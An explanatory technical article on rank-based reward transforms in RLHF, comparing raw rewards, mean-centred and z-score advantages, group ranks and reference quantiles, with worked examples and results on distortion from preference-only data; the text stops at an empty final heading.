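# What rank-based reward transforms discard about reward magnitude

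## What is a rank-based reward transform?

A rank-based reward transform is a step in training a language model by reinforcement learning. After a reward model scores several responses to the same prompt, the transform replaces each score with a number that depends only on the response's rank, such as third of eight or better than 70% of a comparison set. The rest of training uses these new numbers. They show which of two responses scored higher, but not by how much or whether either was good.

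### How a score changes a model

Rank-based reward transforms are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against that reward model. Rank transforms are used in the last step.

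A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the model's whole reply. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training shifts those probabilities. A separate network, the reward model, gives each prompt and response a single number, $r(x,y)$. It is typically a language model with a small extra output layer. In each training step, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each.

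The reward model's numbers reach the policy through the advantage, a signed number $A_i$ that the algorithm attaches to each response in the group. The basic update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y_i$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and a response with an advantage of zero contributes nothing. A response's contribution is proportional to its advantage, so an advantage of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as an advantage of 1. Common algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) add a clip that removes a response's contribution once its probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction. Lambert notes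 that these algorithms behave much like the plain update before they reach that limit.

Left to itself, this process overshoots. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases its score too far can end up producing repeated text or fluent reasoning with badly wrong answers. Most RLHF systems therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The policy then maximises

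$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It grows fastest when the policy favours text that the reference model would hardly ever write. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. (Many developers who train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, now switch the penalty off.)

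This objective has an exact solution, which *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses as its starting point. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Any transform that changes the gaps between scores therefore changes the policy that training aims for, even if it preserves their order.

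### Where the scores come from

Reward models for open-ended writing mostly learn from pairs. A person reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better, and the developers turn many such choices into a numerical score by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and the constant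 can even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A single score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, but a gap of 3 is, in theory, the log-odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Whether the gaps produced by trained reward models match the actual log-odds is an empirical question.

### Five signals

Developers can pass the reward model's output to the policy in several forms. The simplest is the raw reward, $r_i = r(x, y_i)$. If it serves directly as the multiplier in the update and every score is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones, though it pushes some harder than others.

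The mean-centred advantage removes the problem by subtracting the group's average score:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. The group mean includes the response's own score, but that only shrinks the expected update by a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$. This form is called Dr. GRPO, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a widely used variant.

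What it varies is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the z-score advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}\,.$$

A z-score has no units, so multiplying every score in the group by ten doesn't change it. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine translation, points out the practical consequence that GRPO reinforces a response only if it beats its own group's average, however high or low that average is.

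The group rank advantage drops the scores altogether. Sort the group, give the best response rank 1 and the worst rank $G$, and set

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}\,.$$

The best response always gets 2, the worst always gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. With eight responses, the step is about 0.57. GOPO, the method of Choi and colleagues, trains on exactly this formula, and they chose the limits to match two standard deviations of a standardised variable. A response with rank $k$ outranks $G-k$ of the other $G-1$ responses, so the formula equals four times the share of other responses it outranks, minus two.

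Counting wins can produce a reward without any scores. *RRC* (2026) describes a method that asks a generative reward model (a language model acting as judge) which response is better in each pair within the group, and uses each response's number of wins as its reward. The judge gives no scores, so there is no magnitude to discard. It compares each pair several times. If its verdicts contradict one another, the method looks for the ranking that agrees with as many of them as possible, weighting each verdict by how often the judge repeated it.

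The reference quantile also counts wins, but against a fixed opponent. It is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the response in question:

$$q(x,y) = P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,z) \le r(x,y)\big).$$

A quantile of 0.9 means that a response scores at least as high as 90% of the responses the starting model would write. Unlike the group rank advantage, the quantile does not depend on which other responses the policy produced in the same step. It is a reward and not yet an advantage, since it runs from 0 to 1 and is never negative. QRPO (Matrenok et al.) uses the quantile as the reward in the KL-penalised objective above.

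Developers can't compute the quantile exactly, so they estimate it from the scores of responses sampled from the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 100 to estimate a nearly identical quantity, the calibrated reward, which counts a tie as half a win. By its error bound, 100 samples give estimates for the responses to a prompt that are all within about 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. With 10 samples the bound is 0.43, which is wide for a quantity between 0 and 1.

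*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes a hybrid, a quantile taken within the current batch. With 25 responses to one prompt, a response that beats $k$ of the others gets $(k+1)/26$. Although it is called a quantile, this is closer to a group rank than to a reference quantile, because the comparison set changes with the policy.

### One group, worked through

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 4.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.1. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is about 1.52. Suppose also that ten responses from the reference model score −1.2, −0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.05, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6.

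| Response | Raw reward | Mean-centred advantage | Z-score advantage | Group rank advantage | Reference quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.05 | −2.00 | 0.3 |

Response B gets a negative advantage from the mean-centred and z-score transforms but a positive one from the rank formula. A's high score raises the group's mean above B's score, but B still ranks second of four. The choice of transform therefore changes the direction of B's update as well as its size.

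The transforms also change the gaps between scores. In raw reward, A leads B by 2.9 points and B leads C by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer A to B about 95% of the time and B to C about 52% of the time. The rank formula gives both pairs the same gap, 1.33. Under the quantile transform, B and C are 0.1 apart because exactly one of the ten reference scores, 1.05, falls between them. A quantile gap measures the fraction of the reference model's responses that score between two values, regardless of how far apart those values are.

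### Win rates and quantiles

Developers often judge a trained model by its win rate against the reference model: draw one response from each, compare the two, and count how often the trained model comes out ahead. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write it with ties as half a win:

$$W(\pi) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big), \qquad y\sim\pi,\; z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

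When no two responses tie, the second term vanishes. Now hold the policy's response $y$ fixed and let only $z$ vary. The chance that $y$ wins is the share of reference responses that score below it, and without ties "below" and "no higher than" pick out the same responses. So the chance is $q(x,y)$. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,q(x,y)\,].$$

A policy's win rate against the reference model is the mean reference quantile of its responses, so training on quantiles means training on the win rate. In the worked example, the four quantiles average 0.65. Counting wins gives the same figure, since A beats all ten reference responses, B beats seven, C beats six and D beats three, for 26 wins in 40 comparisons.

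It also follows that the reference model's own responses have a mean quantile of one half. Balashankar and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when there are no ties, these quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for any reward model and any prompt.

The mean quantile equals the win rate only when there are no ties. The quantile as defined above counts a tie as a full win, while the win rate counts it as half, so the mean quantile exceeds the win rate by half the probability of a tie. The difference is negligible for long responses with finely graded scores but large for rewards that can only be 0 or 1. If every response earns the same reward, for example, every quantile is 1 while the win rate is one half.

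### Why rank at all

Advocates of ranking usually argue first that a reward model should be most reliable about comparisons because it learns from them. Choi and colleagues hold that such models are good at telling which response is better but poorly suited to judging how good a response is in absolute terms, so they want the policy's update to rely on the comparisons. Sriraman and Block go further, arguing that if people only ever supply comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering.

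Scores also run on different scales for different prompts. *Compute Aligned Training* gives the example of a reward of 5.0, which might be a spectacular success on a hard prompt and a mediocre failure on an easy one. Balashankar and colleagues tested for this effect in a reward model they had trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They took ten random prompts, scored 100 reference responses to each, and plotted every score against its rank. The points would have fallen on a straight line if the model were perfectly calibrated. On most prompts they were well off that line, by an amount that varied with the prompt. Z-scores solve part of this problem, since they cancel any shift or stretch that applies to a whole prompt. Ranking also cancels distortions that are uneven within one prompt, such as a scale that bunches good responses together and spreads bad ones out.

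The transforms also respond differently to outliers. Suppose the reward model had misjudged response A and scored it 40 instead of 4. The mean-centred advantages become 29.5 for A and roughly −10 for each of the others, so a single score makes the update many times larger than before. Z-scores limit the total, but A gets 1.73 while B, C and D get −0.55, −0.56 and −0.62, so the differences among the three ordinary responses nearly disappear. The group rank advantages don't change. Choi and colleagues derive a bound on the size of the update. With ranks the bound is the same for every group size, because every advantage stays between −2 and 2, whereas with z-scores, under their assumptions about how scores are distributed, it grows with the square root of the logarithm of $G$. Z-scores can't become very large in small groups, though, because none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. For four responses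 that limit is 1.73, less than the rank formula always gives the best response.

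## What does ranking keep, and what does it erase?

In the last example, the top response's score jumped from 4 to 40 and the group rank advantages stayed the same, because that response was still first. They would also have stayed the same if someone had cubed every score in the group, or divided every score by a thousand and added six. In general, let $m_x$ be any strictly increasing function, which means that a larger input always gives a larger output, and replace every score for prompt $x$ with

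$$r'(x,y) = m_x\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

Applying $m_x$ preserves the order of the responses and any ties, so every rank stays the same. The function can differ between prompts because ranks only compare responses to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues prove the same invariance for the reference quantile, where the function must be applied to the reference model's scores as well as the policy's.

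Conversely, if two groups of scores put their responses in the same order, some strictly increasing function turns the first group into the second. We can build one by pairing the scores in order, from lowest to highest, plotting each pair as a point, and joining the points with straight lines. Ranks therefore determine a prompt's scores only up to a strictly increasing function. If such a function can change a fact about the scores, no later processing of the ranks can recover that fact.

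Researchers in black-box optimisation, where an algorithm minimises a function it can only evaluate, wanted this property years before RLHF. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, designed their method so that minimising a function $f$ and minimising $f^3$ are the same problem, and *Stein Variational Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adopts their transform for the same reason. Ollivier and colleagues also note that this invariance means one can compare values of $f$ but not add them. That is a serious restriction for RLHF, because its usual objective is mean reward, and computing a mean requires adding rewards.

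### Level, spread and relative gaps

The scores in a group (unless they are all equal) split exactly into

$$r_i = \bar r + s\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the z-score of response $i$. The mean $\bar r$ is the group's level and the standard deviation $s$ is its spread. The z-scores contain the relative gaps, which show how the differences between responses compare with one another, and they also contain the order. Four scores are four free numbers. One of them goes into the level, one into the spread and two into the relative gaps, since z-scores have to average zero and have a standard deviation of one. Mean-centring discards the level. Z-scoring discards the level and the spread. Ranking discards all four numbers and leaves only the order, which for four untied responses is one of 24 possibilities.

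The table lists four example groups of responses, each from a different prompt and ordered from worst to best. The acceptability threshold is 0, so any response with a negative score is wrong or unsafe.

| Group | Raw rewards | Mean-centred advantages | Z-score advantages | Group rank advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 10 | −3, −2, −1, 6 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
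| B | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| C | −9, −8, −7, −6 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| D | 6, 7, 8, 9 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |

All four groups have the same rank advantages. Z-scores distinguish only A from the rest, because they cancel both shifts and changes of scale. Subtracting 15 from D's scores gives C, and dividing them by 100 and then shifting them gives B. No combination of shifting and rescaling turns D into A, whose top gap is seven times as wide as its other gaps. Mean-centring cancels only shifts, so it also distinguishes B. C and D differ only in the raw rewards column, even though every response in C fails the threshold and every response in D passes it.

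Ranking, GRPO and Dr. GRPO all treat a group of failures like a group of successes, so each reinforces the −6 in group C exactly as strongly as the 9 in group D. Ranking and z-scores both discard the spread of the rewards, although they can react very differently to small errors in the scores. Of these methods, only ranking discards the relative gaps between rewards.

Relative gaps between rewards can determine which policy has the higher mean reward. Suppose a cautious policy always writes the second-best of a group's four responses, while a gambling policy writes the best or the worst with equal probability. In group D the cautious policy averages 8 and the gambling policy 7.5, but in group A they average 3 and 5.5. The two groups have identical ranks, so no calculation on ranks alone can determine which policy is better. Group rank advantages average 0.67 for the cautious policy and 0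 for the gambling policy in both groups, so they favour the cautious policy even in group A, where its mean reward is lower. Z-scores favour the policy with the higher mean reward in both groups.

Ranking loses less when a checker simply marks each response right or wrong, because there is then only one gap to lose. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The GOPO formula needs some rule for ties. Ollivier and colleagues average over all the places that tied candidates could occupy, and under that rule the formula gives

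$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{2(G-k)}{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{2k}{G-1}.$$

These are the mean-centred advantages multiplied by $2G/(G-1)$, so on right-or-wrong tasks, ranking with averaged ties is Dr. GRPO with a larger step. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that in the limit of large groups, this division changes what training maximises from the success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. That function is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO, unlike ranking with averaged ties, gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost never or almost always solves.

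Some developers keep the spread on purpose. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, build a reward between 0 and 1 from three parts. A language model marks each criterion in a list written for that prompt as met, partly met or not met. It also gives the response an overall grade, and a program checks any hard constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit. When they train on this reward, they switch off the division by the standard deviation, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.4 produces a larger update than one whose rewards differ by 0.04. Subtracting the group mean still removes the level. The level is more meaningful here than in most reward models, because a score near 1 means that a response did nearly everything the prompt required. Yet scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same advantages as 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

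### Adding a constant and rescaling

Losing the level sounds like the worst of the three losses, but for the standard objective it is harmless. Let $d(x)$ be the share of training prompts that are $x$, and add a constant $b(x)$ to every score for that prompt. The policy's new mean reward is

$$\sum_x d(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y)+b(x)\big] \;=\; \sum_x d(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;+\; \sum_x d(x)\,b(x),$$

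because the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ sum to one for each prompt. The last term does not involve the policy. Every policy gains the same amount, and the one with the highest mean reward keeps its lead. The KL penalty doesn't contain the rewards at all, so adding it back changes nothing.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The Bradley-Terry model also ignores per-prompt constants, so training a reward model only on comparisons does not fix the level of its scores on each prompt. Ranking discards this same level. Rafailov and colleagues also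 note that earlier RLHF work had already shifted the scores to average zero on each prompt.

Rescaling is another matter. Suppose one policy averages 5 on each of two prompts, while a rival averages 7 on the first and 4 on the second. The rival leads by 5.5 to 5. Adding 100 to every score on the second prompt gives 55.5 to 55, with the same winner. Multiplying the second prompt's scores by 3 instead gives the first policy 10 and the rival 9.5, so the winner changes. (This requires some conflict between the prompts. If a policy could pick the best response to each one independently and paid no KL penalty, the same policy would win under any positive rescaling. Real policies use one set of parameters for all prompts, and they usually can't.)

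With a KL penalty, rescaling matters even for a single prompt. Suppose the reference model generates each of a group's four responses a quarter of the time, and $\beta=1$. By the exact solution from the previous section, the optimal policy generates the best response 99.9% of the time in group A, 25.4% in group B, and 64.4% in both C and D. These figures depend on the spread and relative gaps of the rewards but not on their level, which is why C and D match. If we instead train on reference quantiles, which are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in every group, the optimal policy generates the best response 35% of the time in all four groups.

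The optimal policy depends on the rewards and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so doubling one prompt's rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$ for that prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rescaling to train a model to solve a problem in at least one of $k$ attempts. It shows that ordinary training reaches this goal exactly if each prompt's right-or-wrong rewards are multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For four attempts, the multiplier is about 2.9 when $p^*$ is 10% and 0.004 when it is 90%, so training puts more weight on hard problems. A rank transform applied after the multiplication would undo it.

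Balashankar and colleagues prove a general version of the 35% result. When there are no ties and the reward is the reference quantile, the optimal policy has the same win rate against the reference model, and the same KL divergence from it, on every prompt and for every reward model. With $\beta=0.1$, their formulas give the optimal policy a win rate of 90% and a divergence of 1.3 nats, whether the original rewards for a prompt's responses differ by hundredths of a point or by whole points.

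Level matters when a decision compares scores with a fixed value. The proof above requires the constant to be added to every option, but an acceptability threshold does not shift with the scores. A filter that blocks responses with negative scores would block all of group C and none of D. Best-of-N selection, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score, does not depend on level. The proofs in *Whether or Where?* (2026) use only the ranking of the scores, and the method returns the −6 from group C just as it returns the 9 from group D. However, a rule that keeps drawing until a response scores above 0 does depend on level, and would stop at the first response in D and reject all four in C. If declining to answer is worth 0 whatever the prompt, the policy should decline in C and answer in D, but the ranks of the four answers do not show which it should do.

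### Group ranks and reference quantiles

The two main kinds of rank have behaved alike so far, but they differ in whether they can reflect progress. Group rank advantages always sum to zero. Suppose a policy produces group C for some prompt at the start of training and group D for the same prompt at the end. Every response has improved by 15 points, but the rank advantages haven't changed.

Ollivier and colleagues point out an apparent paradox. If an algorithm ranks candidates against its own current output, the average quantile is constant by construction, so its gradient is zero. As the algorithm improves, the same candidate ranks lower. They solve this by freezing the comparison at each step, so that the algorithm improves on its previous version. GOPO does much the same, because it computes the advantages first and then treats them as fixed multipliers. The update still works, but the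 mean rank can't be used to measure progress. To track GOPO's training, Choi and colleagues plotted the mean raw score from the reward model, whose magnitude their updates ignore.

A reference quantile compares each response with a fixed set of scores from the reference model, so the mean quantile can rise during training. Suppose the reference model's scores on the prompt are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The responses in group C then all have a quantile of 0, those in group D have quantiles of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the mean rises from 0 to 0.75 over training. QRPO uses this quantile directly. Matrenok and colleagues show that, at the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, their method raises a response's probability only if its quantile is above about 0.77. It would therefore push down all four responses in group C, but in group D it would push up the best two and push down the rest. None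 of the three advantages in the table could treat the two groups differently.

This level is still only relative to the reference model. If the reference scores on group C's prompt ran from −15 to −5, the quantiles in C would be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as in D, and QRPO would reinforce two responses that fail the threshold. Adding the same constant to the policy's scores and the reference scores is one of the increasing functions that leave quantiles unchanged.

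The quantile also cannot exceed 1. If the reference scores run from 0 to 10, responses that score 11 and 50 both get 1, and responses that score −1 and −50 both get 0. The reference quantile loses even the order of these responses, which group ranks would have kept. Balashankar and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a higher score never gets a lower quantile, though it may get an equal one.

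In practice, developers estimate quantiles from a limited number of reference samples, so a response can get the maximum quantile of 1 even if the reference model sometimes beats it. A response that beats 99% of the reference model's outputs will beat all of 20 samples about 82% of the time, and all of 100 samples about 37% of the time. When it does, it gets the same estimated quantile as a response that the reference model would never match.

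When Matrenok and colleagues trained on Magpie-Air, a dataset of responses from a model stronger than the ones they were training, most of the training responses scored at this end of the scale, in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution. Extra reference samples barely helped, and QRPO did well with a single reference score per prompt, which reduces the quantile to 0 or 1. This is reassuring about how much sampling QRPO needs, but it is weaker evidence on whether the lost differences mattered, since most of the extra reference scores would also have fallen below the training responses and so could not have told them apart.

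They acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once a model has improved far beyond its reference, and they suggest training in rounds with a new reference model each time. They note that Meta's Llama 3 models went through several such rounds with a different preference method. A new reference leaves room for the quantiles to register further improvement, but it also returns the policy's mean quantile to one half at the start of each round. A mean of 0.75 in the second round therefore measures wins against a stronger reference model than the same mean in the first.

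## How does ranking weigh a large gain on one prompt against small gains on others?

Suppose policy P always gives a response that scores 1. Policy Q answers the same prompt with a response that scores 1.1 in 95% of cases and −100 in the rest. Q wins 95% of its comparisons with P, yet its mean score is −3.96. If the failures scored 0.9 instead, Q would still win 95% of the time, but its mean would be 1.09, higher than P's. Win rate counts each comparison only as a win or a loss, so losing by 101 points lowers Q's win rate no more than losing by 0.1.

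### A rare disaster during training

Suppose the policy in training answers a medical question in one of two ways. Half the time it first asks what other medicines the patient takes, and the response scores 1. The other half of the time it recommends a dose at once, and the response scores 1.1 or −100 with Q's probabilities. In a group of eight with four responses of each kind, all four direct responses push on the same early choice, so the net push towards answering directly is the sum of their advantages. The table gives that sum, with tied responses each given the average of their ranks.

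| Advantage | No failure (81% of groups) | One failure (17% of groups) | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | +0.2 | −50.4 | −9.9 |
| Z-score | +4.0 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Group rank | +4.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |

Only the mean-centred advantage discourages the dangerous habit on average. The rank formula encourages it even in a group that contains a failure, because the other three direct responses still take the top three places. Z-scores preserve the relative gaps within each group, but they don't discourage the habit on average either. GRPO divides the mean-centred rewards by a standard deviation of 0.05 in a group without failures and about 33 in a group with one failure, so the failure counts for less than the small gains.

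Mean-centring also has a drawback, since it learns from rare updates about 250 times as large as the usual ones. The problem with ranking also disappears if the policy can distinguish the direct answers that will fail from those that won't. All three methods give a failing response a negative advantage, so such a policy would learn to avoid the bad doses. Ranking does harm when the failures come from a habit that usually raises the reward slightly.

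### Trade-offs between prompts

The same arithmetic applies when the large loss and the small gains fall on different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100. Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, even though A's improvement is worth 100 and B's total only 0.4.

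Ordinal data show which response is better, and cardinal data also show by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm restricted to ordinal comparisons of responses can always choose the model that its developer likes best. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparison data are identical, the algorithm must return the same model to both, and one developer doesn't get the model they prefer.

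The proof also covers a rank transform applied to a perfect reward model. If one reward function puts a gap of 100 on the medical prompt and 0.2 on the style prompt, and another has those gaps the other way round, both produce the same ranks and hence the same trained policy. By a companion theorem, two reward functions express the same preferences between models exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a>0.$$

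The offset $b(x)$ can vary from prompt to prompt, which is the harmless shift in level described earlier, but the scale $a$ must be the same for all of them. Ranking can rescale rewards differently on each prompt, so it loses the size of a gain on one prompt relative to a gain on another.

As with rescaling, this matters only if prompts compete. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that they do. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it started. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a higher loss on a held-out example can reflect poor generalisation rather than a trade-off, and it does not show that the model's actual response got worse.

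### How much can be lost?

Researchers who study voting measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method loses half the achievable utility in the worst case. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) apply the idea to language models in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treating prompts as voters and the strategies a model learned in pretraining as candidates. In their simplest example, a model can't tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. The table gives one set of numbers that fits this example.

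| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total but never comes first. If each group contained one response from each strategy, the group rank advantages would add up to +2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so training would favour A. The mean-centred advantages would add up to +0.23 for A, −0.77 for B and +0.53 for C, so training would favour C.

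Zhao and colleagues think that many reasoning habits resemble C. Backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its work, adds needless words on easy problems but corrects mistakes on hard ones. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found one correct answer with backtracking and one without it for each question, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them as a human labeller would. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This shows how comparisons can count against a useful habit, but the test favours that outcome because both answers were always correct, which excludes the cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one.

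The paper's general theorem shows that, for any pretrained model with $|S|$ strategies and any training method, some utility function gives a distortion of at least order $\sqrt{|S|}$, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The theorem assumes that there are many more prompts than strategies or internal representations, so the model can't treat every prompt individually. It holds even if the utilities on each prompt sum to 1, because comparisons still omit the relative gaps within a prompt. The paper also cites a voting rule that achieves constant distortion using a number of numerical ratings that grows only as $\log^2|S|$. A developer who ranks a reward model's scores already has a numerical rating for every response, but these ratings are only useful here if they track real utility.

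Noise in human choices can supply some of the missing magnitude. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by a constant $b$. (They call it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the price of KL divergence.) A larger $b$ means that people more reliably choose the response they like better. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

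$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 1.08 for $b=1$, 2.5 for $b=5$ and 5.0 for $b=10$.

The paper's main setting is a single prompt on which users disagree, but its result extends to model leaderboards, where each vote comes from a random user with a random prompt. In an example based on the proof, model A is worth 1 and model B is worth 0 on 20% of prompts. On the other 80%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1. With $b=5$, A wins 99% of votes on the first set of prompts and 38% on the rest, or 50% overall. The vote is a tie even though A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

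Without noise, A would do even worse. It gets 38% of the votes on the prompts where it is slightly inferior because people with weak preferences often choose the response they like less. When a reward model ranks the responses, the higher score always wins, so A would win only 20% of comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that once $b$ is so large that choices become deterministic, the choices contain no information about how strongly a person prefers a response. The lower bound grows without limit as $b$ approaches that point.

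Some of these results favour win rates. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival within the same KL limit can beat more than half the time, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion exactly matches the lower bound. Ordinary RLHF, which fits one set of scores to everyone's comparisons and then maximises the mean score, has a distortion of at least about $b$ when $b$ is large, and under a KL limit its distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. So if a developer has only comparisons from people who disagree, the win-rate method has the better guarantee. Ranking the scores of an ordinary reward model does not provide that guarantee, because in the examples where RLHF fails, the pooled scores put the responses in the wrong order, and ranking would preserve the error.

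Repeated questions can also recover magnitudes. With one vote per user and task, more data only improve the estimate of the average win probability, which can rank models differently from average utility. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) therefore ask each user to compare the same two models on the same task $d$ times. If one model wins $W$ of the $d$ votes, they estimate the utility difference as $(H_W - H_{d-W})/b$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0=0$. With four votes and $b=1$, a 3–1 result gives 0.83 and a 4–0 result gives 2.08, so a unanimous vote counts two and a half times as much. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally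 better. But the votes must be independent, and a person who sees the same pair again is likely to remember the earlier answer. Repeats are also scarce in practice, and Aiyer and Shao note that one large public dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison from each person who had rated four coffees, then used held-out ratings to measure the utility people received. In the worst-served group of drinkers, Nash learning had a mean distortion of 1.28, which fell to 1.08 with a version that could serve different coffees to different groups. This fits the theory, since a policy that can treat different cases differently has fewer trade-offs to make, although coffee ratings are very different from medical advice.

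### Asking people for the magnitudes

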